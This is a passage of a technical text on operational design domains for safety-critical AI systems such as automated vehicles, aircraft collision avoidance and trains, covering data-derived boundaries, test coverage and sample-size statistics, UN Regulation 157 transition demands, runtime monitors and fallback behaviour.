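Even when experts know all the attributes, they may not know how these constrain one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that some of these relations are almost impossible to define in advance, for instance when they depend on the weather. They propose deriving the ODD from records of conditions that belong in it.

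Engineers first label the records as inside or outside the ODD and set aside some of the inside records. They merge inside records that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish, so that a thousand near-identical flights do not push the boundary outwards. Each remaining inside record becomes an **anchor point** in a space with one axis per attribute.

Each anchor has a **local affinity**, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how close another condition is to it. For a single attribute, the affinity of condition *x* to anchor *xᵢ* is:

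*αᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *xᵢ*)² / 2*σᵢ*²)

This is a bell curve that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The width *σᵢ* determines how fast it falls. With several attributes, each has its own width and the squared terms add up inside the exponent.

The widths come from the spacing of the data. Let *N* be the number of anchors, *dᵢ* the distance from anchor *i* to its nearest neighbour, and *D* the median of those distances. For a single attribute, leaving out a very small lower limit that keeps the calculation stable, the formula is:

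*σᵢ*² = *D*² × ln *N* × exp(−*dᵢ*/*D*)

An anchor far from its neighbours gets a narrow curve, so one isolated record extends the boundary only a little.

A program then combines the local affinities into a single score:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α_N*(*x*))

Several fairly close anchors can together produce a high score, but the score never exceeds 1. A condition is inside the ODD if its score is at least the **membership threshold**.

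Suppose the only records are of take-offs from two airports, at 2,000 and 4,000 feet. With two anchors 2,000 feet apart, the formula gives a width of about 1,010 feet, rounded here to 1,000. A third airport at 3,000 feet is 1,000 feet from each anchor, so both local affinities are 0.607 and the combined score is 1 − (0.393 × 0.393), or 0.845. For an airport at 5,000 feet, the local affinities are 0.607 and 0.011, and the combined score is 0.611. With a threshold of 0.8, the airport at 3,000 feet is inside the boundary and the one at 5,000 feet is outside, even though each is 1,000 feet from its nearest anchor.

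Engineers can also add conditions they know to be outside the domain. They choose a maximum score for these points, below the membership threshold. The program finds the outside point that exceeds the maximum by the most, then narrows the curve of the anchor that contributes most to that point's score, without moving the anchor. It repeats this until no outside point exceeds the maximum.

In the example, suppose the engineers label take-offs at 5,000 feet as outside and allow them a score of at most 0.2. The current score is 0.611, mostly because of the anchor at 4,000 feet. Halving that anchor's *σ*² reduces the score to 0.375, and halving it again reduces the score to 0.145, which is low enough. But these changes also reduce the score at 3,000 feet from 0.845 to 0.660, which puts that airport outside the boundary even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

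This side effect was modest in Christensen and colleagues' tests on artificial domains. All 72 configurations met the limit for outside points, and the adjustment caused at most 5% of the previously passing held-out inside points to fail.

After the narrowing, the engineers set the final threshold using the inside records they set aside. They first decide how often they are willing to exclude a condition wrongly. If they accept 10% and have 999 records, they use the 100th lowest score as the threshold. A future inside condition drawn in the same way as those records then has at most a 10% chance of scoring below it. This guarantee does not limit how often the method wrongly includes a condition.

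### Why simpler shapes fall short

The simplest way to enclose a set of points is with a convex hull, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band would take around them. A hull contains every straight line between its points, so it fills in any dents and holes in the set. For example, the automated vehicle may drive at 70 km/h on a dry road but only 40 km/h in rain of up to 7.6 mm/h. The hull includes the condition halfway between these two permitted extremes, 55 km/h in rain of 3.8 mm/h, where the vehicle would be driving 15 km/h too fast.

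Polytopes, shapes with flat sides, work well for ODDs that experts write, because an expert can place a side at each known constraint. They can only approximate curved relations, such as braking distance rising with the square of speed. The hull is also a polytope, but deriving it from data does not reveal which empty areas it should leave out.

Christensen and colleagues compared their kernel method with the hull on artificial domains of known shape, using 1,000 anchors. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true shape, where 1 is a perfect match. For a domain made of two separate discs, the kernel method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488. For a banana shape, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. The hull scored slightly higher on a ring, at 0.898 to 0.892, because the hole was only a sixteenth of the disc. However, the hull's errors were inside the hole and, on average, much further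 from the true boundary than those of the kernel method.

Established statistical methods did about as well as the kernel method on these simple shapes, and some did slightly better. The kernel method's main advantage is that the same records produce the same boundary in whatever order engineers load them, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a certifier can reproduce the result. The method also lets engineers impose a limit at points known to lie outside the boundary.

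Adding attributes makes the threshold much more important. In a five-attribute test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method classed 86% of outside points as inside, because many weak affinities added up to a high score. Thresholds set from held-out records worked far better, excluding between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points across three artificial domains, including one with five attributes.

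The aviation test used two parts of a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The researchers had 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal, and they already knew the intended ODD of each. They tested each boundary on a million conditions, with the threshold set to wrongly exclude 10% of conditions. More than 99% of the conditions the method classed as inside the ODD were inside it. But the method found only 59% of the conditions inside the ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal.

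The 10% figure applies only to conditions that resemble those in the recorded flights. Half of the test conditions were spread evenly over slightly more than the full range of each attribute, and the recorded flights included no data from large parts of the intended ODD. The method excluded most of those parts, which is cautious but would make a collision-avoidance system very restrictive.

In a further test, the researchers removed a dangerous region from the vertical domain, where aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of points from that region. The kernel method included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers added records from the region as outside points.

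### Where a system has been and where it is safe

Records show where a system has operated, not where it operates safely. Christensen and colleagues accept this objection. Their boundary includes unsafe conditions if they appear in the records labelled as inside the domain, and excludes safe conditions if they don't. They have not tested what happens when some labels are wrong or when conditions change between development and use.

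Leaving safe conditions out of an ODD can do harm, because it can exclude the situations in which people need the system most. Aircraft rarely come close to colliding, so records of ordinary flights contain few near misses. A boundary drawn around those records could leave a collision-avoidance system outside its ODD just as a collision becomes likely. Engineers can add simulated near misses, but the boundary then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

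Including unsafe conditions is the more serious problem. Suppose a combination of wind and speed causes an accident once in 10,000 flights, and the records contain 9,999 uneventful flights and one accident under practically the same conditions. The method works only if the inside and outside points are separate, so someone has to label the combination as inside or outside before the calculation starts. If they treat the accident as bad luck, the combination stays inside. The merging step also means that one uneventful flight shapes the boundary as much as 9,999 do. The program keeps the count as evidence of coverage but does not use it to estimate risk.

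The method cannot detect that an attribute is missing either. If the records omit temperature, the warm take-off at 14,000 feet will have a high score, because its record looks the same as those of take-offs that really are inside the domain.

Because of this objection, engineers cannot claim that operational data gives them a safe boundary, but the boundary they find in the data can still be useful. Christensen and colleagues present it as a supplement to limits that experts write, and as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A cautious maker could treat a condition as inside the boundary only if the experts allow it and the records support it.

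The two boundaries will often differ. In the flight envelope, the experts allow take-offs below sea level, but there are too few records of them, so the engineers can either collect more data or not use the model there. There may also be plenty of records of cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5, above the written limit of 0.4. A thousand such take-offs would be good evidence that the limit doesn't match how people use the aircraft, but the engineers would still have to test whether the model gives the right answer at that speed.

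## Showing that a system is safe inside its boundary

To find out whether a model gives the right answers inside its ODD, engineers have to run it on test cases and generalise from the results to the whole ODD. The test set needs **coverage**, meaning that it includes every relevant kind of condition in the ODD, and **representativeness**, meaning that each kind appears about as often as it will in use.

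Wiesbrock's two testers, who measured 94% and 86% for the same classifier of cats and dogs, had coverage without representativeness. They can correct this without taking any new pictures, by working out the accuracy for each animal separately and weighting it by the animal's real share, which is 4/7 for cats and 3/7 for dogs:

(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) = 90.7%

This works only because both testers included both animals. If one of them had photographed no dogs, no weighting could supply the missing 85%.

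A tester who takes 1,000 pictures at random will get the mix about right, but a breed that appears in one picture in 5,000 has an 82% chance of being absent. Even if the classifier gets that breed wrong every time, the measured accuracy barely changes. This hardly matters for pets, but the rare picture from a train's camera might show a person lying on the track.

### How fast conditions multiply

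Testing every combination of conditions is impractical even for a modest ODD. Suppose an ODD has 12 attributes, such as rain, light and traffic density, and a tester divides each into five bands. This gives 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. At one simulated test per second, testing them all would take nearly eight years.

Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. The 12 attributes form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,650 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) used a computer search to find 38 tests that cover all 1,650.

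There is good evidence that failures in conventional software usually depend on few conditions. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, one or two parameters cause most failures, and nearly all failures involve at most six. But pairwise testing can easily miss failures that need more than two. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes an error that occurred only with a particular combination of dose, days elapsed, pump time and battery status. Four attributes with five values each have 625 combinations, so 38 tests can cover at most about 6% of them. Covering every four-way combination would take at least 625 tests, and every six-way combination at least 15,625.

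Pairwise tests can also miss many failures in learned models. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four AI models 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded the photographs in five ways and the wording of the questions in five ways, each at four strengths, giving 400 combinations per question. In one case, a model still answered correctly when either the photograph was slightly blurred or a few characters in the question were swapped, but the two changes together turned its answer from "black" to "brown".

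For two of the models, Wan and Wang looked at the questions that the model answered correctly under each change alone but got wrong under some combination. A pairwise set of 25 tests found only 53–57% of these questions. Trying the harshest combinations first found 65–68%, and trying them in an order based on where other models had failed found about 80%. When only a few tests can be run, a record of similar systems' failures may therefore be a better guide to choosing them than covering the combinations evenly.

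Of the questions that passed all 25 of the harshest combinations, 11–14% still failed under a milder one. Each strength used its own random edits, so a harsher version did not simply add damage to a milder one. Real weather can behave similarly, since a light drizzle may smear a lens that heavy rain would wash clean. Testing only the corners of an ODD can therefore miss failures inside it.

Combinatorial sets also give a misleading average, because they include rare values about as often as common ones. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested an object detector with sets that covered every pair, triple or quadruple of conditions. None of the sets reproduced the developer's stated accuracy, and the test data resembled the training data less as the coverage became stricter.

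### Adding probabilities to the list of conditions

Wiesbrock tries to achieve both properties with a **probabilistically extended ontology** (PEON), which adds to an ontology the probability of each combination of conditions.

The modeller first divides each attribute into classes, such as "cold" and "warm" for temperature. An abstract test case combines one class from each attribute, such as "cold, snow, morning". The modeller then looks up, for example in weather records, how often each class occurs regardless of the other attributes. These frequencies are the **marginal distributions**.

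Next, the modeller states how the attributes depend on one another. Suppose it snows in 5% of hours and is cold in 20%. A program that treated the two as independent would set 80% of its snow scenes in warm weather. The modeller therefore adds the rule that snow falls only when it is cold. The program then assigns 5% of cases to cold with snow, 15% to cold without snow, and 80% to warm without snow. Snow still totals 5% and cold 20%, so both marginal distributions are preserved.

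Many dependencies are looser than this. For example, temperature tends to peak around midday, but some middays are cold. To model such a dependency, the modeller draws a curve and chooses how much noise to allow around it. An algorithm then finds probabilities that follow the curve as closely as the marginal distributions permit. The modeller doesn't have to fill in a large table of conditional probabilities, or redo it whenever someone splits a class in two.

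Finally, the program draws abstract test cases at random according to these probabilities and gives each one specific values. For example, "fast", defined as 50–150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then render the scene for the system under test.

The modeller also has to decide when to stop dividing the classes. Under Wiesbrock's **uniformity hypothesis**, a class is fine enough when the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within it. If a detector misses people in dark coats much more often than people in light ones, "person" is too broad a class. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could carry out this refinement systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as practical. The hypothesis can also fail because of a novelty, where the ontology lacks the attribute that matters.

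Wiesbrock and Großmann tried the approach on a pedestrian classifier whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets spread evenly over the combinations gave a clearly different figure. Sets that matched the marginal distributions came much closer, and sets that also included dependencies came closer still, even though the researchers had estimated these from public statistics and their own experience. But they took all the test pictures from the training data, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a known figure, not how accurate the classifier would be on a real street.

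### A model of train operation

Wiesbrock's main example is a model of the conditions an automatic train might meet. The program first chooses a category of line, such as urban, with a probability of 0.1, or freight, with a probability of 0.4. It then builds the track from three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. High-speed lines tend to get long, gently curved sections, while urban lines tend to get short, sharply curved ones. The program adds weather, signals, a station, a wood and two roads that cross the track, then runs a train and two cars through the scene.

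The example shows that it is possible to write and maintain such a model, but many of the model's probabilities are placeholders. It places signals uniformly at random along the track, and its cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing. This makes it unsuitable for estimating how often a train would hit a car. Wiesbrock has yet to compare the method with conventional testing on a real AI system.

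Even a rough model lets people challenge its assumptions. A railway operator who reads that 40% of lines carry freight can object that the true figure is 20%, which they could not do if given only a folder of 100,000 unlabelled pictures. The maker can then reweight the existing results, provided the tests include every class that matters.

### How many tests are enough

Once testers can draw representative cases, they can use statistics to decide when to stop. In one of Wiesbrock and Großmann's examples, a developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. The stopping rule requires at least 9,326 tests and allows at most 513 failures. It is designed to confirm a true claim 80% of the time and reject a false one 80% of the time, which is lenient for a system that could kill someone.

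A maker with a stricter target might plan to accept no failures at all. Suppose the maker of the hospital shuttle wants to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, where a failure is any trip on which it would have hit something without a safety driver. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the maker needs enough trips to make this chance 5% or less:

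(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the maker needs 29,956 trips without a failure, which takes about 20 months at 50 trips a day. The 95% means that a shuttle failing on 1 in 10,000 trips or more would have at most a 5% chance of completing that many trips without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular shuttle is good enough.

The test is also hard on good systems. A shuttle that fails on 1 in 20,000 trips is twice as good as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for tests that tolerate some failures:

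*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* is the rate the maker expects. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the risks of wrongly rejecting a good system and wrongly accepting a bad one. If the maker sets these risks at 20% and 5%, *z*₁ is 0.84 and *z*₂ is 1.645. With *p*₀ at 1 in 10,000 and *p* at half that, the maker needs about 200,000 trips. Giving a good shuttle an 80% chance of passing takes nearly seven times as much testing.

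Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the ODD, and that the system doesn't change during testing. Thirty thousand video frames from one sunny afternoon amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. If the maker retrains the shuttle's model after a failure on trip 20,000, the retrained shuttle is a different system and the count starts again.

Road or track tests alone are impractical for showing that a failure rate is very low. Wiesbrock considers a requirement that a train fail to detect at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. Showing that the train meets it would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Wiesbrock recommends generating cases in simulation, but then the result also depends on how closely the simulated people and cameras match real ones.

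### What an average can hide

Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, it misses about 1 in 100 million people on average, which Wiesbrock counts as meeting that requirement. Yet it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, and at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes applying the requirement to each group separately and drawing test cases for each group from the conditions in which its members appear.

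Wan and Wang's results show the same problem without any difference between groups of people. For questions that had passed under every separate change, their two models failed on less than 0.6% of the combined conditions. But those failures were spread so widely that 26–29% of the questions failed under at least one combination. A buyer who saw only the 0.6% figure might think nearly every question was safe.

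The hospital shuttle's ODD could also include a dangerous combination of conditions. Suppose low sun on a wet road occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, and the shuttle fails on 1 in 50 of those trips but on no others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000, well within the limit. A representative test of 30,000 trips would include only about 30 such trips and have a 55% chance of recording no failures.

Oversampling would expose the problem. The maker could add 3,000 simulated trips with low sun on a wet road, which would produce about 60 failures. Dividing 60 by all 33,000 trips would give a failure rate of 1 in 550, far too high, because the test set now contains much more low sun than the real route. The maker corrects for this by multiplying the failure rate in low sun by how often low sun occurs on a wet road:

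1/1,000 × 60/3,000 = 1/50,000

The maker should report both the average rate of 1 in 50,000 and the rate of 1 in 50 for low sun on wet roads. The average depends on the estimate that these conditions occur on 1 trip in 1,000, which could easily be wrong. The 1 in 50 rate doesn't depend on that estimate, and it gives the maker a good reason to exclude these conditions until the shuttle improves.

Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest a more general version called stratified sampling. Testers run a first batch to estimate the failure rate in each class, then give more tests to classes that are common or have uncertain results. This makes the estimate of the average failure rate more precise, but a rare class may still get very few tests. If a failure in that class could be fatal, the maker should set a minimum number of tests for it, whatever its share of trips.

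### Dividing the domain into small cells

Another way to keep corners visible is to divide the ODD into **micro-ODDs**, small cells that each have their own limits. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, proposed them for a car that has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Their starting point was a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye. If both cars are travelling at speed *v*, the distance is:

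*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*)

The following car takes time *ρ* to respond and may accelerate at *a* during that time. It can then brake at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front can brake at up to *B*. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for cases where the following car has better brakes and the two could collide before either has stopped.

They calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If the car in front can brake at up to 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity, and the following car can brake at 0.6 g or more, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the following car is on ice and can manage only 0.05 g, the distance rises to 695.3 metres. The longest distance in their table is 727 metres. A car that used one limit for the whole ODD would have to leave that gap even on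 a dry road in summer, which would make it impractical.

With separate cells, the car can follow more closely on dry roads than on ice. Engineers can prove that the following distance for each cell is safe in that cell's worst conditions, then check the calculation with a physical test. Koopman and colleagues recommend splitting a cell only if this allows a usefully shorter distance in common situations and the car can tell the new cells apart. Separate cells for two kinds of ice are of little use if the sensors cannot distinguish them.

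The proof holds only while the software has selected the right cell. If it selects the dry-road cell on ice, the car follows at 40 metres when it needs almost 700. Koopman and colleagues accept this and confine the uncertainty to the selection, where prior knowledge can help. For example, the software can switch to a more cautious cell before a bridge in near-freezing weather, without waiting to detect ice. Testers still need to measure how often the software selects the wrong cell, and the 3/*p* calculation applies there too.

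Testing every cell by statistics alone takes many trials. The table of following distances has 42 cells, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each would take about 1.26 million trials in total, without a failure. A real system would have more cells, because its ODD would also need to be divided by speed and other factors. Proofs can reduce the testing needed for braking, which follows known physics, but engineers have no comparable formula for predicting whether a camera will recognise a pedestrian.

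Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested perception in a very small domain. They simulated a shunting locomotive on one route through a Munich rail yard, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and divided the route into four scenarios. They used plain cubes with edges of up to 3 metres as obstacles, to avoid listing every object that might be on the track.

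In 56 runs, the locomotive's software handled the smaller cubes fairly well but missed the largest. Detection began to flicker at about 2 metres, and the software failed to group the laser points from larger cubes into a single object. A tester who assumed that small obstacles were the hardest to detect might have tested only those and missed this fault. On curves, the software also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track because its map was too coarse. The runs were too few and too similar to give a failure rate, but they revealed specific faults that engineers can fix.

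### Stating what the system must do

The locomotive had another fault that no list of conditions would have revealed. When the track was clear, it drove into the correct siding and kept going, because nobody had programmed it to stop at its destination. The run counted as a failure only because Schäfer and Cichon had written a requirement that the locomotive stop there.

An ODD therefore needs an accompanying list of **behaviour competencies**, which state what the system must be able to do in the conditions the ODD describes. The hospital shuttle's ODD includes cyclists, so one competency might be to follow a cyclist at a safe distance and overtake only when there is enough room. Without it, testers would know to include a cyclist in the test but not how the shuttle must behave to pass the test.

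Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, apply this pairing to systems classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote. They use the ODD and its competencies throughout a system's life to restrict its use, find cases where it fails and estimate the residual risk.

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants as well as safety components in lifts and medical devices. The ODD of a screening tool might cover applications in German or English for warehouse jobs. One competency could be giving an application the same score whatever name is on it. A tester can check this by submitting the same application twice under different names. Another competency could be sending an unreadable file to a person instead of rejecting the applicant.

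Some of the seven requirements that Stettinger and colleagues want high-risk systems to meet are much harder to test this way. Technical robustness can be expressed as a maximum failure rate in stated conditions. But for social and environmental well-being, it is difficult to say what a screening tool would have to do with a single application to pass.

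## What happens when a system leaves its boundary

A maker can use test results to find faults and lower the failure rate inside the ODD, but has few such results for conditions outside it. The maker can still reduce how often the system ends up outside the ODD, detect quickly when it does, and prepare a safer response than carrying on as normal.

An **exit** happens when conditions move outside the ODD while the system is operating. Makers can anticipate some exits, such as the end of a motorway. For the others, they rely on a **runtime monitor**, a component that checks whether conditions are still inside the ODD. The system may then ask a person to take over. If nobody does, the fallback has to bring the system to a minimal risk condition without human help, and someone has to decide when the system may start again.

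### An exit under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this whole sequence for automated lane keeping, which is much like the Level 3 motorway feature. The car steers and controls its speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and is the source of the figures below.

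The driver can switch the feature on only if seven conditions hold. The driver must be belted into the seat and available to take over. The road must be of the right type, and the weather and infrastructure must allow operation. The car must have passed its self-check, have no relevant failure and have a working data recorder. If any of these conditions stops holding, the system must normally prompt the driver to take over at once. This list is wider than an ODD that covers only roads and weather, because a sleepy driver or a failed sensor can end automated driving even when the road and weather are suitable.

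The regulation calls the request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the car's motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough that the car could stop before the event even if the driver never responds. The table shows the result at 130 km/h, assuming the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre starts and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows it to aim for.

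| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal starts, with a sound, a vibration or both | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest time for the warning to escalate and include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the stopping manoeuvre, if the driver has not responded | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car is stationary | 524 m |

The system therefore has to start the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

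The system has no such notice of an unplanned event. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry, and the system has to start the demand as soon as it detects the event. Suppose it detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead. At 130 km/h the car reaches the fog in 5.5 seconds, well before the stopping manoeuvre can normally begin. The system may slow down, but it has to keep driving until the driver takes over or the manoeuvre starts. It therefore needs some ability to drive in fog, even though that is outside its ODD. A careful maker would set the boundary some way short of the conditions in which the feature fails.

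During the demand, the car's own screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving, such as films. The driver can take over by steering. The driver can also take over by holding the wheel, but only if the system confirms that they are looking at the road or mirrors or have turned towards the driving task, so grabbing the wheel while still looking at a phone should not be enough.

If the driver does not respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be a hard shoulder or its own lane. A feature may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during this manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the car can start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

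Once the car has stopped, the feature switches off and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can use the feature again only after restarting the engine and only if all seven conditions hold. After emergency braking to avoid a crash, however, the feature stays on and may drive off by itself, because a sudden obstacle is part of the driving task and doesn't necessarily take the car outside its ODD.

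The regulation also covers a driver who falls asleep. The system has to detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect, it must start a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver could therefore go 55 seconds without showing any sign of being awake before the car begins to stop, and the car covers about 2 km in that time. This is tolerable while the road and weather stay within the ODD, because the feature is still driving, but if the lane markings disappear meanwhile, nobody is ready to take over.

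### What a better monitor is worth

All the time limits in the regulation start from detection, so they do nothing about an exit that the monitor misses. A simple sum shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of operating time that the system spends outside its ODD. The monitor detects a share *d* of that time, and raises false alarms for a share *a* of the time inside. The rate of harm is *r_in* inside the ODD, *r_fb* during fallback and *r_out* outside it without detection. The overall rate is:

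*R* = (1 − *e*)[(1 − *a*)*r_in* + *a* × *r_fb*] + *e*[*d* × *r_fb* + (1 − *d*)*r_out*]

Suppose, for illustration, that a system is outside its ODD 1% of the time, and that it causes 1 harm per million hours inside the ODD, 10 in fallback and 1,000 when it is outside it undetected. With no monitor, *R* is about 11 per million hours, and about 91% of the harm occurs during the 1% of time outside the ODD.

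A monitor that detects 95% of the time the system spends outside its boundary, and never raises a false alarm, reduces *R* to 1.59. Raising detection to 99% reduces *R* to 1.19. However, engineers often improve detection by making a monitor more sensitive, which also produces more false alarms. If the more sensitive monitor raises false alarms for 5% of the time the system spends inside its boundary, *R* becomes 1.63, slightly worse than with the original monitor. The more sensitive monitor is better than the original only if its false-alarm rate stays below about 4.4%.

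False alarms matter so much because the system spends 99 hours inside its ODD for every hour outside. With 99% detection and 5% false alarms, about 83% of the time in fallback is unnecessary. The calculation also leaves out how people react to false alarms. A driver who has taken over five times for no visible reason may respond more slowly the sixth time, which would raise *r_fb*.

Delay counts as missed detection too. If a typical exit lasts a minute and the monitor takes three seconds to detect it, *d* cannot exceed 95%, even if the monitor detects every exit. The hospital shuttle's ODD allows rain of up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute. If a shower of 20 mm/h starts suddenly on a dry day, the average takes about 23 seconds to pass the limit. Until then, the shuttle still counts as inside its ODD, although it is already driving in heavy rain. A shorter averaging period would react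 faster but would also let a brief splash trigger the fallback.

The sum counts all undetected time outside the boundary as equally dangerous, which probably understates the risk. Low sun that blinds a camera can hide both a pedestrian and the evidence that the camera is blind, so the exits a monitor misses may be more dangerous than those it catches.

### What each kind of monitor misses

The simplest runtime monitor measures the attributes in the ODD and compares them with their limits. It might read a rain gauge, a clock and a map. Engineers can test each check separately, and an investigator can see afterwards which limit the system crossed. But this monitor can check only the attributes someone listed, and it depends on accurate measurements.

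A second kind looks for unfamiliar inputs. It compares a camera image, or a neural network's internal response to the image, with the training data and scores how unusual the image is. It could flag smoke even if nobody had anticipated it, but it could also flag a harmless lorry with a strange advertisement on its side.

Unfamiliarity is also difficult to measure. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind tested models that estimate how probable an image is, after training them on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than pictures of the kind they were trained on. A monitor that raised an alarm only for improbable images would not have flagged the house numbers.

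Christensen and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their comparison because such a detector would need separate training and assurance, as well as its own ODD. Their own method avoids these requirements, but even if it detected every exit instantly, the 10% false-alarm rate they allowed would still leave *R* at 1.98 in the illustrative sum.

A third kind checks whether the system itself is working properly. United Nations rules for lane keeping require the system to check continuously for failures and to confirm how far its sensors can detect objects. One way to confirm that distance is to require that the system has detected at least one object at the declared range since the car started. A dirty lens or misaligned radar might make the system fail this check, and so might smoke, because it shortens the distance at which a camera can detect anything. The check therefore gives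 some protection to the first car that meets smoke, even if its maker forgot to list smoke. The protection is weaker if the system confirms its range only once, at the start of a drive. When the system detects no objects, it also has to determine whether the road is empty or its sensors are failing to detect what is there.

The table applies the three kinds to cases from car and aircraft ODDs.

| Case | Attribute check | Unfamiliar-input detector | Health check |
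|---|---|---|---|
| Rain above the limit | Detects it if the gauge works | May detect it | Detects it if rain shortens sensor range |
| Smoke, which the ODD does not list | Misses it | May detect it | Detects it if smoke shortens sensor range |
| Failed rain gauge | Detects it only if a missing reading counts as outside | Misses it | Detects it |
| Roadworks that the software misreads as normal road | Misses them | May detect them | Misses them |
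| Take-off in warm air, with no record of temperature | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Unrecognised lorry while every ODD condition holds | Misses it | May detect it | Misses it |

A maker can combine the monitors and start the fallback if any of them raises an alarm. Suppose each monitor detects 80% of the time the system spends outside its boundary and raises false alarms for 2% of the time it spends inside. One monitor alone gives an *R* of 3.25. If their errors are independent, three monitors together detect 99.2% of the time outside and raise false alarms for 5.9% of the time inside, and *R* falls to 1.69. This large improvement depends on independence, which is a strong assumption when several monitors share a camera.

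### Refusing and stopping

The simplest response is to refuse to start. The lane-keeping feature does this when the driver tries to switch it on in fog, and an aircraft can stay at the gate. Software that suggests drug doses can withhold a suggestion for a patient unlike those in its tests, as long as a clinician is there to decide instead. A chatbot can also decline a single request, but an agent halfway through a task, like a moving car, is past the point where it could refuse to start.

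Stopping works well for the slow hospital shuttle. It is much more dangerous on a motorway, where a driver who does not expect a stationary car can hit it. The lane-keeping regulation reduces this risk by requiring faster cars to be able to change lanes, but there may be no hard shoulder, or the failure that caused the stop may also prevent a lane change. The regulation requires the greatest reduction in risk achievable in the circumstances, so a "minimal risk condition" may still carry a high risk.

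The danger of the fallback also affects how sensitive the monitor should be. Raising detection from 95% to 99% is worthwhile only if false alarms stay below 4.4% when fallback causes 10 harms per million hours, or below about 0.4% when it causes 100. A maker could therefore make the feature safer without changing the monitor, by limiting it to motorways with continuous hard shoulders.

China's new mandatory standard is similar. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure prevents it from reaching the roadside safely. The standard, published in July 2026, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

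The global rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 are less specific about where a vehicle should stop. They use the term "mitigated risk condition" and cover features both with and without a person who can take over. According to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, which are very different outcomes for the passengers and the traffic behind.

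In April 2026, SAE International proposed clarifying in the guidance that a car must aim for a safe, lawful stopping place after leaving its operational design domain, whether or not it has a person to fall back on (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Days later, another document recommended waiting until the next phase of work to explain how cars with and without such a person differ, because the expert group had not fully explored the difference (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

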